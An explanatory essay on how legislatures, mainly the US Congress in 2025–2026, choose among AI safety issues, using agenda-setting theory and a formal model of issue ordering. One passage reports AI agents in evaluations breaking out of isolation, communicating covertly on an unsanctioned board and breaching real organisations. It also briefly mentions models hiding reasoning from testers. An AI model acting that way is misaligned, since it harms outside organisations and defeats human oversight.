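# Which AI safety laws come first: how legislatures with little time choose and order the issues

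## Why can a legislature take up only a few AI safety issues at a time?

The legislative agenda is the set of issues a legislature takes up in a given period, and their order. It is always shorter than the list of issues on which some member wants a law. AI safety laws are rules intended to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through accident, misuse or a failure of human control. They cover several separate issues: how companies must test their models, what they must report when something goes wrong, who pays for damage, and who may buy the most powerful chips. A legislature with time for only a few major laws in a term cannot settle all of these at once. Any issue it leaves aside stays under the status quo, meaning the existing rule or lack of one.

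The main example here is the US Congress, which sits for two-year terms. The 119th Congress began in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both chambers and ends on January 3, 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and take over that day under a Republican president. Any bill still unpassed when the 119th Congress ends lapses (The Indian Express, *US Congress lame-duck session explained*, 2026), and its supporters have to start again.

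### The competing issues

Most of the proposals target frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Evaluation standards would specify how these companies should test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and which results should delay its release. A technical agency would write the tests, and a regulator would penalise companies that skipped them. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) describes 2025 laws in California and New York that partly implement this approach. They require frontier developers to assess the gravest risks and adopt safety frameworks, which are written plans for managing those risks.

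Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell a government office when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it. The California and New York laws include this requirement. A regulator or an attorney general would enforce it, mostly by fining companies that fail to report.

A law on independent audits would require an outside firm to check whether a developer follows its safety plan. A regulator would decide who may audit and would receive the results. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a bill that requires yearly third-party audits in addition to the duties found in the California and New York laws.

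Developer liability laws determine who pays after an AI system causes harm. A statute could let injured people sue the developer, define how much care the developer owes them, or shield companies that followed approved practices. Courts would enforce the statute case by case, so it would need no new agency.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Compute and chip rules could restrict exports of advanced chips, or require data-centre owners to identify their customers and report very large training runs. The Commerce Department, which already runs US export controls, would probably enforce them. The 28 data-centre laws that states had enacted by July 2026 mostly deal with electricity prices, water, taxes and oversight of the sites, rather than chips or training runs.

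Emergency shutdown powers would let a named official order a developer to stop training a model or withdraw it from use, and the developer could appeal in court. The Trump administration has already restricted or delayed releases of some leading models on national-security grounds, according to Babwah Brennen. A statute would set when an official may do this and for how long.

Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, mainly burdens the states. It can come with or without a federal standard. *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) traces a proposal without one. The first version would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. A later version cut this to five years and covered only states that sought federal broadband grants. Courts would enforce the preemption by setting aside state laws when a company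 or the federal government challenged them.

### From introduction to signature

Four things limit which of these ideas can become law: staff expertise, committee time, party leaders' attention, and floor time, which is the limited hours a full chamber has to debate and vote. A bill on incident reporting would face these limits in roughly that order.

Staff first have to turn the idea into text. They must decide whether a model that breaks out of a test environment counts as an incident if it does no damage, which companies have to report incidents, which agency takes the reports, and who pays for the agency's work. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, a think tank's table of federal AI bills, has separate columns for implementation, enforcement and funding, and a drafter has to think about all three. Few congressional aides have the technical background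 for this, and Congress closed its own technology advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

State lawmakers have the same difficulty. The free-market Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) argues that they have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of what they propose. That is an argument for waiting, but many legislatures instead copy laws from other states. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots (programs that imitate a friend or partner) in the first half of 2026, and Babwah Brennen found that most of them build on two earlier laws from California and New York. Copying a tested text saves much of the drafting, so legislatures are probably more likely to take up issues on which another legislature has already acted.

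After introduction, a bill goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get past committee. House members introduced 3,653 bills in 2024, according to the Congressional Record's *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). House committees sent on 557 House bills that year, the House passed 474, and 159 became law. Some of the bills that advanced dated from the year before, so the figures give only a rough survival rate. Committees save time by handling related bills together. In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of them about AI chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

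A bill that wins a committee vote is not guaranteed a floor vote. In the House, the Rules Committee, which works closely with the Speaker, controls the schedule for contested bills. In the Senate, the majority leader has the most say. The Congressional Record's table for 2024 lists 285 measures pending on the House calendar and 500 on the Senate's. A bill needs the leaders' support to advance, and they have mostly not wanted one on AI. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that in mid-September 2026, grim warnings from industry leaders had given some members a new sense of urgency, just as most were about to leave Washington until after the election. Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could slow down without being told to. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for immediate action, but his party appeared ready to wait for the majority it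 expected in January. Leaders of both parties had shown little interest in earlier proposals, including a comprehensive bipartisan one.

Floor time is the easiest limit to measure. The House met for 595 hours in 2024, or about fifteen 40-hour weeks. If it had done nothing else, it could have spent a little over an hour on each of the 557 House bills from its committees. The Senate met for 800 hours, but it also has to vote on the president's nominees. The pace was similar in 2026. By the end of July, the House had met for 373 hours and the Senate for 612, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026).

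Both chambers save time by passing uncontested bills almost without debate. The House can suspend its rules by a two-thirds vote, and the Senate can act by unanimous consent. This is how Congress can pass laws on subjects such as ticks and red snapper, which were among the 36 laws the president approved between September 2 and November 3, 2026, even when it has no time for AI. A single senator's objection is enough to send a bill through the slower regular process, where, as Lima-Strong explains, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. The shortage of time therefore most affects bills that somebody opposes, and most of the issues defined above have opponents.

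Members can get around the limited time by attaching measures to a must-pass bill, such as the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes almost every year. For a standalone bill, the two chambers must still agree on a single text and send it to the president. Vetoes are rare, but Congress overrode none of the four in 2024, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. From January 2027, a Democratic Congress will need those same majorities to override a veto.

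All four limits tighten in the last weeks of a Congress. On November 30, 2026, Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) quoted a Politico report that members had less than three weeks on the schedule and a December 11 deadline to prevent a government shutdown. Its list of pending business included the defence bill, the farm bill, nominations, energy permitting, college athletics and a ban on share trading by members, but no AI bill. NPR's *Congress is coming back to Washington. Here's what to expect* (2026) added a probable vote on impeaching the defence secretary, and expected Democrats to be unwilling to compromise so close to taking over.

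### How many AI bills become law

By November 3, 2026, the 119th Congress had produced 138 public laws, 72 in its first session (National Archives, *119th Congress*) and 66 in its second (National Archives, *Public Laws*). The three Congresses before it finished with 344, 362 and 274 (National Archives, *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers*). *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (DeSilver, 2026) ranked its mid-October total as the second lowest in four decades. Yet TribLive calculated in 2026, from data on the tracking site GovTrack, that members were on pace to introduce more than 23,000 pieces of legislation, the most since 1977–78.

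The only figure for AI bills in Congress is a rough one, the "dozens" that Bullis (2026) reported in September in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Only one of the 138 laws has a title that points to AI, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images, including deepfakes, published without the subject's consent. A law can also address AI without its title showing it, as the defence act of December 2025 did with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. But no law in either list puts general safety duties on frontier developers.

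The same lists give a rough idea of how few large laws a Congress passes. Of the 72 laws from the first session, 22 only cancelled a federal agency's rule. Only six of the 138 laws run to more than 100 pages, and those six account for 84 per cent of all the pages. Four of them are annual spending or defence acts, and a fifth is the Republican budget act of July 2025. The sixth, the housing act of July 2026, is the only very long law on a subject that Congress was free to ignore. Length is a crude measure, since the stablecoin act of July 2025 set rules for a whole class of digital money in 48 pages, and an AI law could be as short. Even on a generous count, Congress has room for only a handful of large optional laws in two years.

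States have fifty agendas instead of one, and they pass far more. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 634 AI bills and 99 AI laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. For 2026, the Free State Foundation cites a tracker of the National Conference of State Legislatures that had over 800 bills from 44 states and the District of Columbia by March 20. Babwah Brennen counted 109 enacted AI laws by July 1, against 121 at the same point in 2025. (His total for the whole of 2025 is 159, so he and MultiState evidently draw the boundary of an "AI law" differently.)

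The 109 laws came from 29 states, an average of fewer than four each. This is partly because some legislatures meet rarely. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every other year. Safety in the narrow sense also makes up a small share of state AI bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) puts 5.4 per cent of the bills in the category of AI safety, 2.9 per cent in frontier models and 2.5 per cent in liability, compared with 14.6 per cent in government use of AI. By mid-2026 California and New York had frontier safety laws, Illinois was close to enacting one, and Connecticut had adopted only one part of such laws, protection for employees who report dangers.

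### Three meanings of agenda-setting

Somebody has to decide which bills get the few places, and scholars call this agenda-setting. In media studies, the term also means the influence of news coverage on which problems people think about. In much of voting theory, it means control over the alternatives within one issue, such as whether members of Congress who have taken up incident reporting choose between a deadline of three days and one of thirty, or between three days and no duty to report at all. The order of AI safety laws depends on the choice among issues, which determines whether incident reporting comes up before liability or instead of it. The agenda setter here is the person, party or body that decides which issue or bill comes to a vote.

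Čopič and Katz (2007), in *Auctioning off the Agenda*, show why this power grows out of scarcity. They note that earlier models assumed a bill's chance of reaching the floor did not depend on its content. In their simplest example, two committees each propose a change in their own field, but only one proposal can reach the floor. The Speaker must choose which one goes to a majority vote against the status quo. Both committees want to move policy in a direction the Speaker dislikes. If seniority or chance decided instead, the selected committee would propose the change it liked best, or as much of it as a majority would accept. But the Speaker picks the smaller change, so each committee trims its proposal to undercut the other. As long as each prefers a change in its own field to an equal change in the other's, the trimming continues until no change is left, and the status quo survives even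 though two of the three players wanted to leave it.

Real leaders are stronger than this Speaker because they can refuse to schedule either bill. The example also depends on the committees disagreeing about which field should come first. If neither ranks its own field above the other's, or both rank the same field first, a real change in one of the fields can survive the competition. For AI, this suggests that if a leader wants neither an incident-reporting bill nor a liability bill, the sponsors risk competing to weaken their bills until neither would change anything, unless they can agree on which should go first.

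## What moves an AI safety issue onto the agenda?

A party leader chooses among issues that other people have already drawn attention to. By late 2026, members of Congress could pick from a long list of AI harms, from lost jobs to models that help someone build a weapon, but few had drawn enough attention to compete for floor time. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how issues get that far, mostly using older examples such as pollution and oil spills. Their theories differ on which issues gain attention and how long they keep it.

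### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon set out the best-known theory of how issues reach the agenda in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about the US federal government. He described three largely independent processes, or streams, that run at the same time. In the problem stream, journalists, officials and campaigners persuade others that the government should deal with some condition. In the policy stream, specialists write and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power asks for one. The politics stream covers elections, the public mood and the balance between the parties. An issue rises when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal exists and politicians have a reason to act, all at the same time. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. He thought that windows close quickly, and that somebody, whom he called a policy entrepreneur,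 usually has to connect a proposal to a current problem.

On this account, an issue with a finished bill has an advantage over a more important issue without one. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, shuts down a hospital's computers. Advocates could propose incident reporting, liability or emergency shutdown powers in response. If only the reporting bill has agreed wording and sponsors in both parties, it will probably go first, even if liability would do more to prevent a second attack. The window for legislation closes once Congress has passed something or the news has moved on, and the other proposals have to wait for the next one.

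Kingdon's theory is easier to apply to a law that has passed than to one that has not, because an observer can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political reason afterwards. Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011) point out in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government* that Kingdon and others studied each issue separately, although attention to one issue leaves less for the rest.

### Why attention moves in jumps

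Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner built their theory on this shortage of attention. A government can follow hundreds of issues at once because each agency and committee watches its own field, but the president, the party leaders and the full chambers can deal with only a few at a time. They judge what is urgent from a limited set of indicators and disregard most warnings until the signals become too strong to ignore. Then they turn to the issue suddenly, and often overreact. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe this pattern of long periods with little policy change, separated by short bursts of large change.

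If this theory is right, the number of warnings about AI is a poor guide to when Congress will act. Leaders may ignore ten reports of dangerous model behaviour and rush to respond to the eleventh, though it is no worse than the others. The burst of attention may be short, but the resulting rules tend to last because changing them usually takes another burst. The theory is much less help in predicting which warning will prompt a response.

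Jennings and colleagues argue that whether a government takes up an issue depends partly on how much room its unavoidable subjects leave. These are defence, international affairs, the economy, law and order and the running of government itself. The study examined the annual speeches in which leaders of the United States and five European countries have set out their priorities since the Second World War. For every area except law and order, it found strong evidence that governments took up fewer other subjects when they gave the area more attention. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, national security displaced the environment and civil liberties in the United States.

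A speech can mention far more subjects than a legislature can settle, so competition for space is probably tougher in lawmaking than in speeches. For AI safety, this suggests that an issue does better when its supporters can present it as a matter of defence or the economy. Chip exports to China and AI-assisted cyberattacks are easy to present this way. Independent audits are harder, unless supporters can tie them to one of those threats. A war or a recession in 2027 could also push aside even good AI safety bills.

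### How long attention lasts

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, gave a pessimistic account of how public attention to an issue rises and falls in five stages. At first only some experts and interest groups are alarmed, even though the problem may already be at its worst. Then one or more dramatic events alarm the public, and people believe that the government can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage they learn what a solution would cost, and that many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored, usually while a newer issue is attracting attention. In the final stage the issue attracts interest only occasionally, but still gets more attention than it did before the public discovered it.

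Downs thought that the problems that go through this cycle generally harm a minority, often less than 15 per cent of the population, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are no longer exciting in themselves. AI fits the first two conditions, since few people have so far suffered serious harm from a frontier model, while many use AI products and have money invested in the companies. But new models keep making news, and workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI see the problem as their own. Public interest may therefore fade more slowly than it did for pollution.

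Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting each time the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982, a total of 2,071 changes. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. The 1970s had 67 per cent of the changes in environmental organisations, and the 1940s had 61 per cent of those in defence. The peaks came when public concern was highest or just afterwards.

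However, activity did not return to its old level. In the five areas that allowed a comparison, it averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. Much of the later activity replaced existing bodies. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s. Some of the increase may reflect the growth of the federal government, and a count of organisations misses new duties that an existing agency absorbs. The pattern still supports Downs's view that an issue keeps some of its gains.

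Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs had left open whether the government acts before or after people learn the cost. If it acts before, there will be an office with a budget, and its staff and the groups that depend on it will defend the policy when the public loses interest. A new AI incident-reporting office could therefore outlast the alarm that created it, whereas congressional hearings would leave much less of this support in place.

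### When an accident changes the agenda

Several of these theories begin with what political scientists call a focusing event: a sudden, visible event such as an accident or attack that draws attention to a problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also spur interest groups to act, with some trying to widen the discussion and others trying to contain it.

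The kind of damage makes a large difference. In an earlier book, Birkland described how Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over a law on cleaning up oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Public anger at the visible damage ended the deadlock. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had fewer concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised.

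Birkland's comparison suggests that AI safety issues will move up the agenda fastest when an accident causes damage anyone can recognise, such as a hospital having to turn patients away. Stolen passwords, or a model that hides its reasoning from its testers, would have less effect. How long the attention lasts depends largely on what organised groups do next. A developer could describe an accident with an AI agent as a configuration error in one test, while a safety group could present it as proof that companies cannot control their models. The first description leads to a technical fix and the second to audits or shutdown powers, so groups that dispute what happened are also partly disputing which law should come first.

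### What legislators and voters respond to

Two sets of experiments have tested parts of this process for AI. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Some offices received a story, others received expert information, and a control group received only background on the organisation. One story, according to The Living Library, was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers measured who clicked a link for more material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

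Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control group and stories raised it by 34 per cent, so stories worked at least as well. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, about 128 would have done so after expert information and about 134 after a story. Legislators responded equally to competition and ethics. Engagement was higher in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

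This fits Kingdon's view that people have to connect a problem with a proposal, since one well-told case was enough to get an office to look at the material. But the experiment only measured whether offices clicked a link, which takes almost no effort and is far from granting a hearing. Legislators did not have to give up time for another bill, and no opponent sent the same offices a reply.

In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom, news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk did not reduce concern about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which tested the claim by critics of the focus on human extinction that such warnings distract people from present harms. Other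 headlines described AI's immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. In a University of Zurich article, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

The result is good evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to public opinion, at least over the length of a survey. It does not settle the matter for legislatures, because a committee chair with one free hearing date has to choose between extinction and discrimination, while a survey participant can worry about both. The work of Jennings and colleagues gives reason to expect that one issue will crowd out the other in legislatures.

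Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work at campaign and policy organisations, argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no link to their own lives. They think messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding, since a message can fail to mobilise people without distracting them from other issues. If both are right, voters will press harder for rules on jobs and chatbots than on frontier models, and frontier safety will depend more on experts, focusing events and a few committed legislators.

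### How companies influence the list

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), policymakers who know they lack expertise in AI turn to experts, who mostly work at the dominant technology companies that a law would regulate. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which policy comes to serve an industry or another special interest at the public's expense. The shortage of technical staff in Congress makes the problem worse.

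Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts on US AI policy how companies influence it. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, more than any other method. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and information management in nine. The experts mainly worried that the outcome would be no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. The counts show how widely these experts shared a concern, but not how often companies succeeded in keeping an issue away from legislators, which is difficult to observe because an issue that never comes up leaves few records.

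Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, looked for missing issues more directly by searching technical documents that seven leading developers published between 2022 and 2025, and papers from the main AI research conferences. Developers regularly discussed hate speech, harmful content, false information and malicious use, but paid far less attention to addiction to AI systems and to deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health, two addressed addiction and none addressed deskilling.

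Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons why some AI harms get less research than others. Companies have little financial incentive to make people use their products less, and much academic research follows the industry's lead. Harms that appear in a single output are easier to detect than the slow decline of a skill. Companies also work first on risks that the law already covers. If so, an issue that gets an early law also gets more research, which makes the next law on it easier to write. They acknowledge that this list rests heavily on their own perception, and a keyword search can miss work that uses other terms.

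State legislation also suggests that corporate influence has limits. States have passed several laws on companion chatbots, although emotional dependence on AI was among the subjects that developers and researchers had neglected. Companies may have more control over issues that require inside knowledge of a model, such as which dangerous abilities to test for, whereas parents can see for themselves how much time a child spends with a chatbot.

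### Attention to AI in 2026

Cybersecurity was the first of these specialist subjects to get wide attention in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and gave only selected organisations access to the model. The findings were a warning about what a model could do, but there was no visible damage for the public to react to. Safety groups had argued for years that models should be tested before release. The findings strengthened that case, and so mainly made an existing issue more urgent.

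In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, investigated the attack. It reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

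Most of the remedies people discussed after the attack had been proposed before it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from June, already included incident reporting, independent audits and an emergency power to suspend a model. But the breaches changed the emphasis. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring, expects the new Congress to focus on cybersecurity "especially in light of recent AI agent-enabled cyber breaches". It lists bills that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents. Liability for an agent that acts on its own became a more concrete issue because legislators could now point to a case.

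Despite the breaches, House leaders let the matter wait until after the election. On Jones and Baumgartner's account, the signals had reached individual members but had not yet forced the leaders to clear time for a bill. The attack also resembled Three Mile Island more than Exxon Valdez, which made it easier for the leaders to wait. There was a lot of alarming evidence in technical reports but very little to show on television.

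Election spending affected the politics stream more than the list of problems. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposed a patchwork of state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Such spending can make legislators more or less willing to regulate AI. It has less influence on whether they put audits before liability, because the two sides mainly disagreed about how strict the rules should be and whether states could write them.

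Several candidates with detailed positions on AI won anyway. Crowell & Moring's list includes Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and Abdul El-Sayed, who proposed an independent AI safety agency and a ban on superintelligence. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, opposed local data-centre projects and called for a pause in AI development. Their victories put policy entrepreneurs, in Kingdon's sense, inside Congress. The results do not show how much the spending mattered, because voters had many other reasons to choose a candidate.

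The election result changed what supporters of regulation were willing to ask for. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a Democratic representative who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, explains that the bill's safety and transparency requirements had felt like the most she could hope for under a Republican majority. By December, she considered them a minimum. She now wanted companies to report near misses as well as incidents, and to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the largest laboratories. Trahan attributes the changes to months of feedback and to fast-moving risks, so the election was probably only part of the reason. But it let her expect more of proposals that had been ready for months, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

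It is less clear that voters wanted these particular rules. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects that lead to very different laws, so someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about losing control of AI could both have said yes. The local ballots were more specific. According to Trahan, voters in ten states decided more than 40 measures on data centres and chose limits in all but one. But these measures dealt with the buildings, and a town can restrict a data centre without affecting how a developer tests the models that run there.

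Trahan reads the poll and the ballots together as support for AI rules in general. That is a reasonable reading of how much voters cared, but the evidence doesn't show which issue they wanted Congress to settle. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill that included measures to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. The breaches had drawn attention to cybersecurity and the control of agents, while the campaign had drawn at least as much to power bills and land use. Both gave the incoming Democratic majorities a reason to act on AI, but the majorities still had to decide which kind of AI law voters wanted.

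## If a party can settle one issue per term, which does it choose?

A party that has just won power may have room for only one major law before the next election. Chen and Eraslan (2017), in *Dynamic Agenda Setting*, show why it can be a mistake to choose the issue on which the party most dislikes the current rules. The issues it leaves aside roll over to the next term, when it may be stronger, weaker or out of power, and what it settles now affects what the next government will want to settle. Their argument is a mathematical model with invented issues and numbers. It can show what a calculating party would gain from a particular order of laws, but it contains no data on real legislatures.

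### Why a bad status quo helps the agenda setter

The model extends an older result about bargaining over a single issue. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied local budget votes in the United States. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level the law fixes in advance. Romer and Rosenthal assume the official wants as much money as possible, so the official proposes the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

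A proposer can get more spending approved when the fallback is worse. As Romer and Rosenthal put it, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat." Suppose the median voter wants the town to spend $10 million on schools, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If rejection means spending $8 million, this voter will accept anything up to $12 million. If rejection means that the schools get nothing, the voter will accept up to $20 million. The threat disappears when the fallback is already at or above what the median voter wants, because no majority would then vote for more.

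Oregon's school districts offered a way to check this. They could spend a certain amount without asking the voters, and state law based this fallback on each district's spending in 1916, with growth of 6 per cent a year. Districts that spent little in 1916 had a very low fallback sixty years later, and in many of them it was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would spend more than similar districts with a high fallback. The fallback would make no difference if officials had to compete by offering the median voter's preferred budget. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the test when they published.

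They also concluded that a bill then before Congress could work against its supporters' aim of cutting spending. The bill would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. If most members considered a programme essential, a fallback of zero could let the agency ask for more money than before.

Romer and Rosenthal's follow-up article, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), added uncertain turnout and a series of elections. In *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal wrote that the basic model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Anyone who wants a prediction from it has to specify what the setter and the voters want, what they know, which rules apply and whether voters look ahead.

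A setter who can make several proposals in a row may not need a bad status quo to get their favorite policy. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies. The setter likes w best, then x, then y, then z, and the legislature starts at z. One majority prefers y to z, another prefers x to y, and a third prefers w to x. With three rounds of voting, the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and wins each time. Legislators who foresee this still pass y in the first round, because a majority prefers w to x, and rejecting y would leave the setter enough rounds to reach x. In the three-member version, all three legislators like the final policy less than the one they started with.

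This works in general only if the setter, until she reaches her favourite policy, can always propose a next step that she and some majority both prefer. Ali and colleagues show that she almost always can when a policy has three or more dimensions, and that a bargaining deadline helps her. Their result does not apply to a setter who needs the consent of one particular opponent, because that opponent can keep the status quo by voting no every time. Chen and Eraslan's weaker governments are in this position, so the status quo remains decisive for them.

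### Two parties, two terms and a list of issues

In Chen and Eraslan's model, two parties, D and R, face the same list of issues over two periods, such as two terms of Congress. In each period, one party is in power and can settle one issue. The party in power in the second period chooses from the issues left unsettled. The first government's choice does not affect who governs next.

Every policy is a point on a line. In the worked examples, D's ideal policy on each issue is −1 and R's is 1. With one exception, a party's dissatisfaction is the distance between its ideal policy and the actual one.

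If the status quo on an issue lies to the right of 1, D would prefer even R's ideal to it. Chen and Eraslan call this a Democratic issue. R also wants to move the policy to the left, but only as far as 1. A Republican issue is the mirror image, with a status quo to the left of −1. Both parties want to change the policy in both cases, and the issue is named after the party whose ideal is further from the status quo.

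When the status quo lies between −1 and 1, D wants to move it left and R wants to move it right, so any change would hurt one of them. Only these issues count as controversial. The term is narrower here than in ordinary politics, where two parties can fight bitterly over a change that both want to some degree.

The worse the status quo on an issue is for a party, the more pressing that party finds the issue. D1 is the most extreme Democratic issue and D2 the next, and R1 and R2 are the Republican equivalents. Chen and Eraslan mostly assume that Democrats find D1 most pressing and Republicans find R1 most pressing, which they call partisan preferences. Both parties agree that D1 is more pressing than D2 and R1 more pressing than R2.

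A party with strong power can set any policy on the issue it chooses, while a party with weak power has to leave the other party no worse off than under the status quo. A working-paper version, *Dynamic Agenda Setting* (Chen and Eraslan, 2015), links this difference in power to voting rules. A governing party is always strong under simple majority rule and always weak if decisions must be unanimous. Under a supermajority rule, such as the US Senate's 60-vote threshold, it is strong only if it has enough seats to meet the threshold alone.

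To compare one order with another, let v(x) stand for how well a party likes policy x. Suppose the first government moves one issue from s1 to x, and the second government moves another from s2 to y. A party's total gain over the two terms is then

2[v(x) − v(s1)] + v(y) − v(s2).

The first change counts twice because it is in force for both terms. A party therefore has a good reason to begin with the issue that benefits it most, and it does better with another order only if other gains make up for the loss. The formula also includes what a party gains or loses when its opponent acts, which is the source of all the strategy in the model.

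### Steering the next government

In Example 1, D is in power in the first term and R will be in power in the second, and both are weak. The table lists the four issues and what each party could do with them.

| Issue | Status quo | Weak D moves it to | D's gain per term | Weak R moves it to | R's gain | D's gain when R acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
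| D2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| R1 | −1.4 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| R2 | −1.25 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

The numbers follow Romer and Rosenthal's logic. On D1, the status quo is 0.9 away from R's ideal of 1. The point 0.1 is equally far from that ideal on the other side, so D can move the policy there without making R worse off. On D2, the status quo is closer to R's ideal, so D can move the policy only to 0.25. D therefore gets a better final policy on the issue with the worse starting point.

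If D thought only about the first term, it would settle D1 and gain 1.8 per term, or 3.6 over two terms. R then chooses among the three remaining issues. It could move D2 from 1.75 to its own ideal and gain 0.75, or move R1 from −1.4 to −0.6 and gain 0.8, so it settles R1. Both −1.4 and −0.6 are 0.4 away from D's ideal, so R's change doesn't affect D, whose total gain is 3.6.

If D settles D2 first, it gains 1.5 in each term, or 3.0 altogether, 0.6 less than before. But D1 is still open when R takes over. R can gain 0.9 by moving it from 1.9 to 1, more than the 0.8 it would get from R1. So R settles D1, and D also gains 0.9, for a total of 3.9.

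D could also start with a Republican issue, but R would still take D1 afterwards, and D would get only 1.7 from settling R1 first or 1.4 from settling R2 first. Its best choice is therefore D2. Chen and Eraslan call this steering, because D leaves D1, its own worst problem, unsettled so that R will take it up. This works because R is weak. R would have to bargain with D on R1 and would get only part of what it wants, but it can set policy on D1 at its own ideal because D prefers that to the status quo.

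The result depends on a fairly exact arrangement of the issues, in which R gains less from R1 than from D1 but more from R1 than from D2. If the status quo on R1 were −1.5 instead of −1.4, R could gain 1.0 from R1 and would take it whatever D had done. Steering also makes sense only if D expects to lose power. If D stayed in office with weak power, it would get 5.1 from taking D1 and then D2, and 4.8 from the reverse order. Steering therefore leaves D 0.3 better off if R takes over and 0.3 worse off if R does not, so with these numbers D should steer only when a change of power is more likely than not.

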